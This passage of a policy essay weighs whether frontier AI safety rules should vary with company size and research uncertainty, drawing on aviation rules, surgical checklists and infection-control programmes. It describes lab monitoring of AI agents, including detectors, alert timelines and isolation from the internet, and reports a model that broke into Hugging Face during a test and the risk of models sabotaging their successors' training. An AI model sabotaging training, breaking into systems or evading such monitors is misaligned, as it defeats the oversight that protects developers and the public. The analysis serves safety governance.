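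The same reasoning applies to theft. A spy agency wants a model's weights because of what the model can do, and might prefer to steal them from the company with fewer security staff. For models that could automate AI research, Anthropic recommends security strong enough to protect against the most capable plausible attackers who are not under a credible safety regime. It expects this to mean roughly the fourth of the five security levels that RAND, an American research organisation, defined. The security needed depends on the attacker, so a developer's small size is no reason to lower it.

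Company size is more plausibly relevant to the risk of sabotage by AI systems. Anthropic's threshold for this risk covers systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic expects these conditions to apply mostly inside major AI companies for now, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. It also accepts that the safety argument may be fairly simple at first, resting mainly on what the model can't do. A small company that uses a few AI agents with little access could reasonably do less monitoring than a company that uses thousands. But this depends on how the small company uses its agents. It may have only 50 employees because agents do most of the work, which would leave it with more to monitor and fewer people to do it.

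Equal protection costs small companies more relative to their revenue. If tests and security cost $10 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on them, while a company with $50 million spends 20%. Such rules could leave the field to a few very large companies, as Aidan Gomez of Cohere feared the planned Standards Authority would do. Money may not be the only obstacle. Dalton and colleagues cite a national study in which larger hospitals were more likely to adopt innovations, and small developers might also be slower to take up new safety methods.

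These are good reasons to help small companies meet the requirement. A government institute could run the volunteer trial at public expense, several developers could share a classifier, and a cloud provider could rent out computers that already meet the security standard. Lowering the requirement would also save a small company money, but it would move the risk onto people who have no say in it.

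### One aviation rule for large and small operators

American aviation has a safety rule that applies to both very large and very small organisations. It requires a safety management system, a standing procedure for finding hazards, reducing risks, checking that precautions work and keeping staff informed. The Federal Aviation Administration first required this of airlines. In April 2024, it extended the rule to charter and commuter operators, air tour companies and some aircraft manufacturers. Some of the charter operators have only a few aircraft.

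The FAA's rule requires an organisation's safety system to suit its size, scope and complexity. An airline might have a safety department, a database of hazards and several committees. A charter operator with three aircraft could keep its list of hazards in a spreadsheet and review it at a regular meeting. If one pilot does all the work, the FAA waives the requirements that only make sense with colleagues, such as a confidential channel for employees to report hazards. The pilot still has to identify hazards, assess the risks and control them.

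The rule is a useful model for AI, with two reservations. Charter and air tour operators have until May 2027 to comply, so it is too early to know whether the rule has made them safer. Also, some of the FAA's other rules are stricter for airlines than for charter flights. That is easier to defend in aviation, where a small aircraft puts few passengers at risk, than in AI, where a company's size doesn't limit the harm its model could do. AI regulators could therefore copy the way the FAA scales paperwork without accepting more risk from smaller companies.

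For the two companies in the example, that might look like this:

| Duty | Company with 5,000 employees | Company with 50 employees |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on added risk | A novice with the model is at most one and a half times as likely to succeed | The same |
| Test of the model with its safeguards | Runs its own volunteer trial | Has an outside body run an equivalent trial |
| Protection against theft | Employs its own security teams | Rents facilities that pass the same attack tests |
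| Decision on release | Safety department, committee and board | Two named people, one of whom did not help build the model |
| Written record | Separate reports from several teams | One document for a family of similar models |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within the legal deadline | The same |

The small company has far less paperwork, but its model must pass an equivalent test against the same limit. The arrangement also gives the company the defined roles that seem to have helped the internet ventures.

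Some protections are harder to provide in a small company. Anthropic recommends that, once models can automate AI research, no insider, including the chief executive, be able to bypass the rules on using them. A company with 5,000 employees can divide access among many people and have one team watch another. In a company of 50, two or three engineers may control the model's weights, the monitoring software and the records of who used what, and they may all be friends of the founder. Such a company could require two people to approve any access to the weights and have an outside firm keep the records. It would need more outside checking than the larger company, even though it had fewer committees.

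## Should safety practice depend on research pace and uncertainty?

Frontier developers of all sizes work on a technology that changes quickly and that nobody fully understands. Contingency theorists treat both conditions as reasons to rely less on fixed rules, but speed and uncertainty are different problems. A rule can allow in advance for fast change that is predictable, such as the cost of training a given model halving every year, but not for an ability that nobody expects the next model to have.

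### Evidence from research teams and changing markets

Keller (1994), in *Technology-Information Processing Fit and the Performance of R&D Project Groups*, tested Galbraith's idea that unfamiliar work requires people to exchange more information. He studied 98 project groups in industrial research and development, comparing how routine each group's work was with how much information its members processed. Groups in which the two matched produced higher-quality work, but the match did not predict whether groups kept to budget and schedule.

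This supports matching the amount of discussion to the task. A team probing a new kind of model for dangers probably needs more discussion than one rerunning a familiar test. But Keller studied communication, not written rules, and a team can vary how much it talks and still follow a rule that nobody may release the model until the tests are finished.

Benner and Tushman (2002) looked more directly at how standard procedures affect research. *Process Management and Technological Innovation* followed paint and photography companies over 20 years. It measured each company's adoption of process management by its certificates under ISO 9000, an international quality standard that requires companies to document and repeat their procedures. It used citations in the companies' patents to judge how far each invention built on knowledge the company already had. As companies adopted more process management,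 inventions that built on familiar knowledge grew in number and as a share of the total. Benner and Tushman concluded that refining old ideas crowds out the search for new ones.

The companies chose when to seek certificates, so those already turning towards refinement may have been keener to get them. A patent count also doesn't measure safety. Still, something similar seems to have happened on a small scale at Anthropic, whose first framework required full testing every three months. Anthropic found that this led its teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing and better methods, and it extended the interval to six months in October 2024. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the person who led the 2026 rewrite, describes a related problem, in which the old framework concentrated effort on a few prominent measures against theft of model weights, perhaps at the expense of many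 small, dull improvements to general security.

*Optimal Structure, Market Dynamism, and the Strategy of Simple Rules* (Davis, Eisenhardt and Bingham, 2009) uses a simulation to study how much structure a company needs. The simulated company meets a stream of business opportunities. It can respond with rules, which fix some of its actions in advance, or by improvising, which uses more of its limited attention. The company runs out of attention if it has too few rules, and can't adapt its actions to the opportunity if it has too many.

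As the simulated market became less predictable, the best level of structure fell. The range of levels that worked well also narrowed, so missing the best level reduced a company's performance more. Suppose, for example, that the best level in a predictable market is 6, and each point away from it lowers performance by half a point. In an unpredictable market, suppose the best level is 3, and each point away lowers performance by two points.

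| Level of structure | Loss in the predictable market | Loss in the unpredictable market |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies use 5 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Both companies use 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Each aims for its own best level but is one point off | 0.5 | 2 |
| Each aims for its own best level but is three points off | 1.5 | 6 |

Here the company in the unpredictable market could gain more from tailoring than the other company, but it could also lose more if it tailors badly. If both must follow one rule, the rule should be closer to what suits the company in the unpredictable market.

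The simulation supports informal safety practice less than this might suggest. Davis and colleagues found that too much structure generally did less harm than too little, and they advised new companies to add structure quickly in any market. Mistakes in their simulation also led only to missed opportunities. If some mistakes were catastrophic, the best amount of structure would probably be higher, at least for rules that prevent those mistakes.

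This research also doesn't show that each company should set its own safety rules. Frontier developers train similar models at about the same time, and all of them are uncertain about what the models will be able to do. If that uncertainty is similar across companies, it may call for flexible rules, but the same flexible rules could apply to every company. Uncertainty probably varies more between tasks within a company than between companies. For example, checking who has access to a model's weights is fairly predictable work, while finding out what a new model can do is not.

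### Matching the safety method to the task

Gudela Grote, a psychologist who studies high-risk organisations, argues in *Promoting Safety by Increasing Uncertainty* (2015) that organisations can handle uncertainty in three ways. They can reduce it, for example by planning, automating or writing rules. They can absorb it by giving people the skill, time and authority to deal with whatever comes up. Or they can deliberately increase it, for example by encouraging staff to question a plan that others have accepted, which may make an overconfident team safer.

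OpenAI's guidelines for training frontier models, published in September 2026, combine a fixed rule with human judgement and formal dissent. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) reports that a training run stops automatically if staff don't respond in time to a priority alert, without anyone having to decide. Each of the senior leaders who review the safety argument for a run can veto it, so they can respond to problems the rules don't cover. Someone from another team also looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to reply to it. OpenAI was still putting these measures in place when it published the guidelines.

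In *Safer Healthcare*, Charles Vincent and René Amalberti (2016) make a similar argument about whole lines of work. They describe three models of safety and consider none of them best for every purpose.

| Model | Typical work | Attitude to risk | Main source of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Deep-sea fishing, Himalayan climbing | Taking risks is part of the work | The skill and judgement of individual experts |
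| High-reliability | Firefighting, merchant shipping | People don't seek risk but can't avoid it | Teams that notice trouble early and adapt together |
| Ultra-safe | Commercial aviation, nuclear power | People avoid risk wherever they can | Procedures, supervision and refusing to operate in bad conditions |

Airlines are safe partly because they cancel flights when conditions are bad. A fishing crew could copy an airline's checklists, but to be as safe it would also have to stay in port during storms, and it might then catch too little to survive. A frontier developer that wants to be as safe as an airline must likewise be willing to postpone a training run when conditions are bad.

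Training a new frontier model looks most like adaptive work, since experts are exploring something new. But climbers, who also do adaptive work, choose their own risks and mostly bear them. If a developer's experiment goes badly wrong, it may harm people who never agreed to it. The adaptive model therefore seems acceptable only for experiments that can do little harm outside the laboratory, such as those on small models with no internet access. A large frontier training run needs at least the high-reliability model, in which people watch for odd behaviour and have the authority to stop the run.

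Running a released model is more repetitive. The developer knows which model it is running, handles millions of broadly similar requests and can measure how often its classifiers fail. Much of this work suits ultra-safe methods, including fixed access controls and a set procedure for every change to the safeguards. Misuse is the exception. Attackers keep inventing new ways round the safeguards, so the staff who deal with them work more like firefighters adapting to each situation than airline pilots following set procedures.

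OpenAI already varies its safeguards by stage. The main ones in its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) are isolated test environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against large-scale misuse and misbehaviour after release. But the stages overlap. A model with access to tools can damage real systems before its training is finished, and the model that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. The AI Security Institute warned of this kind of problem in October, when it said that risks now emerge during development. Some safety documents still concentrate on release. For instance, the framework OpenAI wrote to meet its legal duties covers the models it has released, but it covers internal models only in some cases, and only for the risk that they get around human oversight.

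In August 2026, OpenAI announced measures that brought ultra-safe methods into research. Its monitoring had focused on the work it considered riskiest, and had not covered every use of tools in training and testing. The company made monitoring compulsory whenever a model at least as capable as its Sol model used tools in reinforcement learning or testing, and whenever Astra used tools for any purpose.

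OpenAI's new monitoring uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. The detectors pass possible problems to more compute-intensive automated investigators, which examine what the model did and any reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the system finding a concern. If the alert is one of the most serious, staff must pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A capable AI agent might do a lot of damage in that hour, so the company also relies on isolating its research systems from the internet.

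Safety practice should therefore vary with uncertainty, but mainly between tasks rather than between companies. Two companies running the same kind of experiment have little reason to use different standards for isolating it, even if one works faster than the other.

### Thresholds that are hard to apply

The main AI evidence that fixed rules work badly under uncertainty comes from Anthropic, which reported in February 2026 that preset capability levels had proved "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing didn't show that the risk was high either, because knowing about pathogens is not the same as being able to grow them. The company supported a trial in a wet lab, where people do practical experiments, but the results were also ambiguous. Such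 studies also took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished.

A trial result that arrives after newer models have been released is useful mainly if it reveals a danger. Suppose a trial takes nine months and the company releases a better model every three. If the trial shows that the old model gave novices substantial help, the newer ones probably do too. But if the old model gave little help, the newer ones may still be dangerous. A company that relies on slow trials may therefore confirm a danger late, and may never be able to show that its current model is safe.

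In May 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer rule out the risk. More than nine months later, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. That uncertainty was reason enough for Anthropic to protect its own models, but it was a weak argument for asking governments and competitors to do the same.

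The threshold for automated AI research has been hard even to define. In February 2026, the test was whether AI could compress two years of earlier progress into one. This could mean either that AI progress as a whole had doubled in speed or that researchers had become twice as productive. Anthropic explained in April that it meant the former. In July, it considered a case in which AI progress would have slowed to half its usual speed, but AI tools kept it constant. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, even though the tools had doubled the speed of progress, because progress might well continue at the same pace rather than accelerate.

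On 10 November, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a financial filing in which the company based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had seen in current models. A day before the announcement, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are consistent, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. But a rule that applies "when a model crosses the threshold" would not have made clear what to do that week.

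Outside experts also found this difficult. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which was based on extensive non-public data, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic has revised its framework at an uneven pace, so its frequent revisions in 2026 may be weaker evidence than they seem that fixed rules go out of date. The company kept its first framework for 13 months. After the rewrite of 24 February 2026, it issued four revisions in 134 days, or about one every five weeks. The last of these, dated 8 July, was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

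Most of the changes in these revisions seem to fix unclear or incomplete rules rather than respond to new technology. The April revisions mainly clarified wording and gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust more power over outside reviews. The May and July revisions reworked thresholds, and the July revision also changed who could read unredacted reports. GovAI notes that Anthropic had promised regular updates from the start.

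The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy is better evidence that rules go out of date. It dropped the requirement to spend 1% of a model's training compute on bringing out its abilities, because new research could make such specific methods obsolete. It also dropped a fixed safety margin, under which tests were meant to give warning while a model was still a sixfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) short of a threshold. Anthropic thought the science of testing was not mature enough to determine how large the margin should be. It has since also found fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid".

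*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems caused by a lack of scientific consensus from those in which people seem to agree on what to do but do it badly. Only the first kind is a good reason to keep a rule flexible. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its framework, it found that some tests had left out basic ways of bringing out a model's abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step. Experts already knew these methods, so a checklist might have prevented the omission.

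### Discretion under commercial pressure

When a threshold is ambiguous, someone at the frontier developer has to decide whether a model has crossed it, and their employer may lose a great deal of money if they decide it has. Under Anthropic's old framework, crossing the highest thresholds would have required the company to pause or slow down on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the person who led the framework's rewrite felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, though they don't think the company made unreasonable decisions.

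Both sides can use this account. The pressure arose because a strict consequence depended on a vague test. A company can remove the incentive to bend the test by making the consequence milder, which is roughly what Anthropic did when it separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. It could also try to make the test clearer, or have someone else apply it. A milder consequence makes it easier for the company to answer honestly, but an honest answer then protects the public less.

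Anthropic's announcement in November fits the idea that milder consequences encourage candour. The company said it had met its threshold for automated research when its framework required it to delay development only in certain competitive situations, such as when it had a clear lead. It is impossible to know whether it would have said the same under the old rules. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also concedes that the flexibility that lets a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing, and relies partly on outsiders comparing companies' risk reports to maintain standards.

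OpenAI's experience with Astra is evidence for keeping some firm rules. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model had critical cyber abilities, so its framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. On 18 August, the company disclosed that it had paused training for two weeks, the first time it had paused parts of its development because of safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

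Six months earlier, the person who led Anthropic's rewrite had predicted that no frontier developer would pause or slow down by a significant amount because of such a policy. Whether OpenAI proved this wrong depends on what counts as significant. Two weeks is short, but the company also kept its largest planned training run on hold and left many Astra workloads paused until they met the new security requirements.

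The framework was only part of the reason OpenAI slowed its work on Astra. The two-week pause must have begun before the finding about Astra, since OpenAI reported the pause as finished only 11 days after that finding, and the Hugging Face break-in had also alarmed the company. OpenAI also decided that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" its existing framework, with stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The framework was therefore out of date in its details, but it still helped to slow the work. A simple instruction to pause can probably stay useful for longer than a detailed list of safeguards, since it doesn't depend on anyone knowing in advance how to fix the problem.

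Companies can also use discretion to be more careful than their rules require. Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up with development. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, presented its measures as voluntary. But leaders can end a voluntary pause as easily as they begin it, and a less cautious company might never begin one. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

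Fast change makes detailed rules go out of date sooner, but it also gives a company under pressure more chances to decide in its own favour. Each new model raises new questions about how to interpret the rules, and the company has less time to answer them before a competitor releases something. Removing detailed rules avoids the problem of outdated ones, but it gives the company even more chances to favour itself.

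### Review dates and triggers

One partial answer is for a company to keep a rule fixed but decide in advance when to reconsider it, by setting a date, a trigger, or both. Anthropic's October 2024 framework, for example, called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months' worth of improvements since a model's original training.

Anthropic's example of doubling the rate of progress is effective compute growing about 81-fold in a year instead of the normal 9-fold. With a difference that large, it helps to have both a date and a trigger.

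| Growth in effective compute | Growth in six months | Time to grow fourfold |
|---|---|---|
| 9-fold a year | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 81-fold a year | 9-fold | 3.8 months |

At the normal pace, the six-month date comes before the fourfold trigger. At double the pace, the trigger comes first, and a company that used only dates would let effective compute grow ninefold between assessments. The same rule adapts to each company's pace without anyone having to decide that the company has become fast, so two companies could follow it and test at quite different intervals.

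Anthropic's current framework relies more on judgement. The company promises a risk report every three to six months, and an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Because the 30 days begin when Anthropic makes that determination, it would have longer to report a danger it was slow to recognise, and a measurable trigger would leave less room for such delay.

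In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how developers divide up their computing power. A safety framework could require a review whenever the first measure rose by a set amount or the second fell. These measures could show that the company's earlier assumptions needed checking, though they would not show whether a model was dangerous.

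Developers can also set deadlines for safety work. In February 2026, Anthropic set a target of building, by January 2027, an internal system that could find ways round its chemical and biological safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished in October, after comparing the system with bounties it had run between April and September. The company judged its own success, but it had set the comparison and the deadline in advance.

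A trigger is of limited use if work continues while people discuss what to do. OpenAI's training guidelines are firmer. 卜 reports that if staff find a problem that could invalidate the safety argument, such as a new security flaw, the company must immediately carry out a plan to pause all affected training runs. Review triggers for a whole framework could work similarly, with the stricter of the old and proposed rules applying until the review is over.

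Reviews can also weaken a rule. When Anthropic doubled its testing interval in 2024, it had just finished a round of tests three days late. Anthropic thought the extra time had improved the tests, which is a good reason, but a company that merely found the deadline inconvenient could have given the same one. Anthropic now publishes each change, and its board must approve it in consultation with the trust. Anthropic also plans to have outsiders check about once a year whether it has followed its procedures, though not whether the results were good. A stricter arrangement would let a company tighten a rule at once but require outside review before it could loosen one.

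## When has a standard procedure made dangerous work safer?

Because hospitals can count deaths and complications, researchers have been able to track the effects of two written safety procedures across many hospitals. One is a checklist for surgical teams, and the other is a set of precautions against infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein near the heart. Both had striking results in early studies, but the results became much harder to interpret once governments introduced the procedures across whole health systems.

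### The surgical checklist

The surgical team goes through the World Health Organization's 19-item checklist aloud at three points. Before anaesthesia, staff confirm the patient's identity, the operation and any allergies. Before the first cut, everyone gives their name and role, the surgeon describes what could go wrong, and the team confirms that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour. Before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that no needle or sponge is missing.

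Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, from large city hospitals in Toronto and Manila to a district hospital in rural Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals adopted the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

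Each hospital had a local project leader, support from its management and a full-time data collector. The researchers told each hospital where its practice fell short, and local staff adjusted the checklist to fit how they worked.

It is less clear why patients did better. More than a third of the overall fall in complications came from one hospital with only 9% of the patients. With the checklist, the share of its patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. Most of that hospital's gain therefore probably came from the antibiotic item on the list. At another hospital, 94% of patients were already getting all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked. The checklist didn't change that figure, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. Better teamwork, which the researchers couldn't measure, might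 explain this. But staff may also have taken more care because they knew they were in a study, or the hospital may have been improving anyway.

In response to these results, the UK's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks, and from July 2010 Ontario made its hospitals report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared 109,341 procedures at 101 Ontario hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted a checklist with 106,370 in the three months after. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Neither change was statistically significant, and no single hospital had a significant fall in deaths.

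### Three explanations for Ontario

Atul Gawande, a surgeon who helped to develop the checklist, suspects that many Ontario teams didn't use it. He points out in *When checklists work and when they don't* that the province did not train teams, adapt the checklist locally or track its use. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in nearly every operation. British hospitals reported the same after a similar order, but observers there saw teams follow the critical elements in only 9% of cases. Lucian Leape, a pioneer of patient safety, made the same argument as Gawande in an editorial quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*. He thought that if a hospital requires a checklist, whoever fills in the form will make sure every box is ticked. Leape also admitted to AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare quality, that he had "a very strong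 bias" in favour of checklists.

Gawande also argues that the study was too small. It covered only three months before and three months after, and a fifth of the procedures were eye operations, which almost nobody dies from. This explanation works better for deaths than for complications. A rough calculation that treats each operation as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.07 percentage points for the change in the death rate, so deaths could have fallen by up to about 18%, or not at all. The data can't confirm a fall of 9%, which would have saved about 64 lives in those three months, but they do rule out a halving. For complications, the same calculation rules out a fall of more than about 5%, compared with the 36% fall in the eight-hospital study.

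Urbach and colleagues think the checklist itself may have done little. Many of its items, such as marking the site of the operation, had been standard in North American hospitals for years. A halving of deaths was also more than the items' separate effects could produce together, and more than earlier research suggested even perfect care could achieve. They add that surgical teams tend to skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. A study that counts only patients who had the full checklist will therefore make it look better than it is.

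The best evidence on this dispute comes from a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, which Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues published in 2015 as *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. Five surgical specialties adopted the checklist one after another in random order, which made it easier to separate the checklist's effect from general improvement over time.

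| | Eight hospitals | Ontario | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the checklist arrived | Volunteer hospitals with local leaders | Province-wide requirement | Staged introduction with training |
| Deaths before and after | 1.5% and 0.8% | 0.71% and 0.65% | 1.6% and 1.0% |
| Complications before and after | 11.0% and 7.0% | 3.86% and 3.82% | 19.9% and 11.5% |

The studies defined complications differently, so the rows are better for judging changes within a study than differences between hospitals. The Norwegian figures after adoption cover only operations in which the team used all three parts of the checklist. When Haugen and colleagues included operations in which teams skipped some or all of it, complications fell by 7.5 percentage points instead of 8.4, so selective use explains little of the improvement. The trial included many more orthopaedic patients after adoption, but the result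 held up when the researchers adjusted for the change in the mix of operations. The overall fall in deaths could have been due to chance.

Reviews of the wider research favour the surgical checklist, but their evidence is weak. *Safety of surgery* (González Mariño, 2024) examined three meta-analyses, all of which linked the checklist to fewer deaths and complications. Most of the underlying studies were not randomised, and González Mariño rated confidence in the pooled results as critically low. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, an earlier review of 25 studies, found mixed results. In one American study it covered, infections after bowel surgery fell from 24.1% to 11.5%, but infections across all types of surgery hardly changed.

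That pattern fits AHRQ's suggestion that checklists may not help where complications are already rare. Ontario's death rate before the checklist was slightly lower than the eight hospitals' rate after it, though Ontario's patients also had more minor operations. The checklist probably reduces complications if teams use it and were missing important steps before. Making it compulsory and asking hospitals to report on themselves brought no clear benefit in Ontario, perhaps because teams ignored it or had little left to gain.

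### Central-line infections in Michigan and England

Central-line infections were a more definite problem. The lines were causing an estimated 80,000 bloodstream infections a year in American intensive care units, and doctors knew how the bacteria got in. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) describes work with 103 units, nearly all in Michigan, on five procedures: washing hands, covering the patient and staff with sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoiding insertion at the groin if possible, and removing lines that patients no longer needed.

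The programme also made the right action easier. Each unit put the supplies on one cart and used a checklist, and staff could stop a colleague who skipped a step, except in an emergency. At the start, only 13 of the 67 hospitals included chlorhexidine in their central-line kits. The researchers wrote to the chief executives, and within six weeks 43 hospitals stocked it on the carts. Teams received their infection counts every month. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a line) to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months.

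The study by Pronovost and colleagues had no control group, and nearly half the units supplied no figures from before the programme. But a later randomised trial elsewhere found that hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend, so at least some of the effect was probably real.

England tried to repeat this success between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called *Matching Michigan*. Almost every intensive care unit in the country took part, and the rate in adult units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 infections per 1,000 catheter-days. On a simple before-and-after comparison, the programme cut the infection rate by 60%.

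But the English units joined in four groups, and each new group started at about the infection rate the previous one had already reached. Infections that patients caught before intensive care, which the programme didn't target, fell in parallel. Something else was evidently reducing infections across the health service, and the programme had no clear effect beyond it. The programme may still have had some effect, because units waiting to join could read about its methods online and start early.

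For *Explaining Matching Michigan* (2013), Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues spent about 910 hours observing 19 English units, 17 of them in the programme, and interviewed 98 staff. Of the 17, one transformed its practice because of the programme, five used it to strengthen work they had already begun, and 11 changed little. The researchers, one of whom was also the programme's senior clinical lead, traced much of this to differences between the English and American programmes that would not appear in a list of procedures.

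| | Michigan | England |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | A prestigious university and the state hospital association | A government agency |
| Novelty | The checklist was new to the units | The procedures had been official policy since 2007 |
| Contact between units | Workshops every six months and regular calls | Two training days, then poorly attended online sessions |
| Who counted infections | Infection-control staff from outside the unit | Each unit decided for itself |

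English staff had been through years of infection targets, which many considered punitive. Some thought they had already solved the problem. In one unit, someone had crossed out the programme's name on a file and written "Exceeding Michigan". Staff in only eight of the 17 units understood that they were meant to use the checklist while inserting a line, not fill it in later, and staff in only two always used it that way. Doctors who thought there was no good evidence for wearing hats and masks sometimes turned against the whole programme.

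In the unit that changed most, staff had assumed they had no serious problem until their own figures showed a high infection rate. A young consultant formed a team of doctors and nurses, and had a senior nurse watch each insertion and interrupt if something was wrong. The consultants accepted the same scrutiny as their juniors, and infections fell to zero.

Other units used similar figures as a reason not to change. Some that found high infection rates dismissed the data as poor, while some that found low rates took them as proof that all was well, though their counts were not always reliable. A separate check of 17 units found that some took eight times as many blood cultures per patient-day as others. A unit that tests less often will find fewer infections. According to *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England*, England responded to this kind of variation by setting up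 a standard national system for monitoring infections.

### Why the procedures worked in some places

The procedures had the clearest effects where staff were not yet consistently using a proven way to reduce a known hazard. Examples include chlorhexidine in Michigan and timely antibiotics in the hospital with the largest fall in complications. Where staff already took such steps routinely, standardising them could add little.

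Staff also needed a result they could count and see soon. An intensive care unit can tell within months whether its infection rate has fallen, and can reconsider its approach if it hasn't. It also matters who does the counting. Infection-control staff in Michigan had less reason to make a unit look good than its own doctors did, while Ontario learned very little from its near-perfect figures on checklist use.

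The evidence on whether staff must believe in a procedure for it to work is weaker. Dixon-Woods and colleagues found that local leaders' sincerity and skill mattered a great deal. But they classified units by how far staff credited the programme with their improvements, so units where staff believed in it were likely to count as successes. Good results may also lead staff to believe in a programme. Their observations suggest that good practice doesn't require belief in a particular programme, since most units handled central lines well, including the two that had never joined.

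Local adaptation helped mainly with how staff carried out a procedure. The Norwegian hospitals adapted the surgical checklist to how their own patients moved through care. Michigan's units chose when to start each part of their programme, and none dropped the handwashing. The earlier study of hospital quality management found that hospitals that customised gained more efficiency, but it can't show that every part of a procedure should be open to change. AHRQ reports that Ontario's experience led Leape to prefer paying for local efforts to introduce checklists over making them compulsory.

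Central direction was still useful in England. Leaders in the five units that built on earlier work used the national programme to get money, compare their infection rates with other units' and tell reluctant colleagues that good practice was no longer optional.

### Rules as limits and rules as resources

Andrew Hale and David Borys (2013) reviewed research on workplace safety rules since 1986 and found two opposing views of what rules are for. On one view, experts work out the safest way to do a job and impose it as a limit on what workers may do. Breaking a rule is bad behaviour that managers should eliminate. On the other view, no rule can anticipate every situation, so skilled workers treat rules as a resource and keep revising them as they learn. Frequent violations may mean that a rule doesn't suit the work.

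The Ontario requirement was close to the first view, while the transformed English unit combined both views. Its staff had a strict procedure, with someone watching every insertion, but they had decided for themselves how to enforce it. Hale and Borys also proposed a combination, in which organisations continually monitor and adapt their rules, and the people who must follow the rules help write and update them in regular discussion with supervisors and technical experts.

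They also distinguished three types of rule, following earlier work by Hale and Paul Swuste. A goal rule states what people must achieve, a process rule states how they must decide what to do, and an action rule states exactly what they must do.

| Type of rule | Example for central lines | Example for model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Keep infections below 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days | Keep the weights from a testing team that tries to steal them |
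| Process | Investigate one mistake every month and agree on a remedy | Assess the risk before giving a new group access |
| Action | Clean the skin with chlorhexidine | Have two people approve each copy |

Michigan's programme used all three types together. Action rules are the easiest to check, but someone can follow one exactly without achieving its purpose, so a rule can stay in place after it stops being useful. Goal rules leave people free to find better methods, but they need a measure that people can't easily manipulate. Process rules suit work in which nobody can list the right actions in advance, though they soon become a matter of filling in forms if nobody takes them seriously.

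Letting workers revise their own rules is riskier at a frontier developer than in an intensive care unit, because a research team with a release date may gain a good deal from a looser test, while a doctor gains nothing from a patient's infection. The team should probably be able to propose changes, but someone without a stake in the release should decide whether to relax a rule.

### A fixed structure for unpredictable emergencies

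The Incident Command System gives firefighters a standard way to organise themselves, although they can't follow a checklist through a wildfire that keeps changing direction. American agencies developed it after wildfires in southern California in 1970, when fire services from different places struggled to work together. It gives them common job titles and terms and a fixed chain of command, with functions such as operations, planning and logistics.

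Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001) studied how a large Californian fire department used the system. It had formal roles and a strict hierarchy, but the department could reorganise itself within minutes. The first officer to arrive takes command and fills only the roles that the incident needs. The commander adds roles from the standard set as the fire grows and removes them as it shrinks. People can switch roles, and a junior firefighter who knows about a particular danger, such as a chemical, can take over the decisions about it without changing rank. If the plan fails, crews can pull back, regroup and try a different one.

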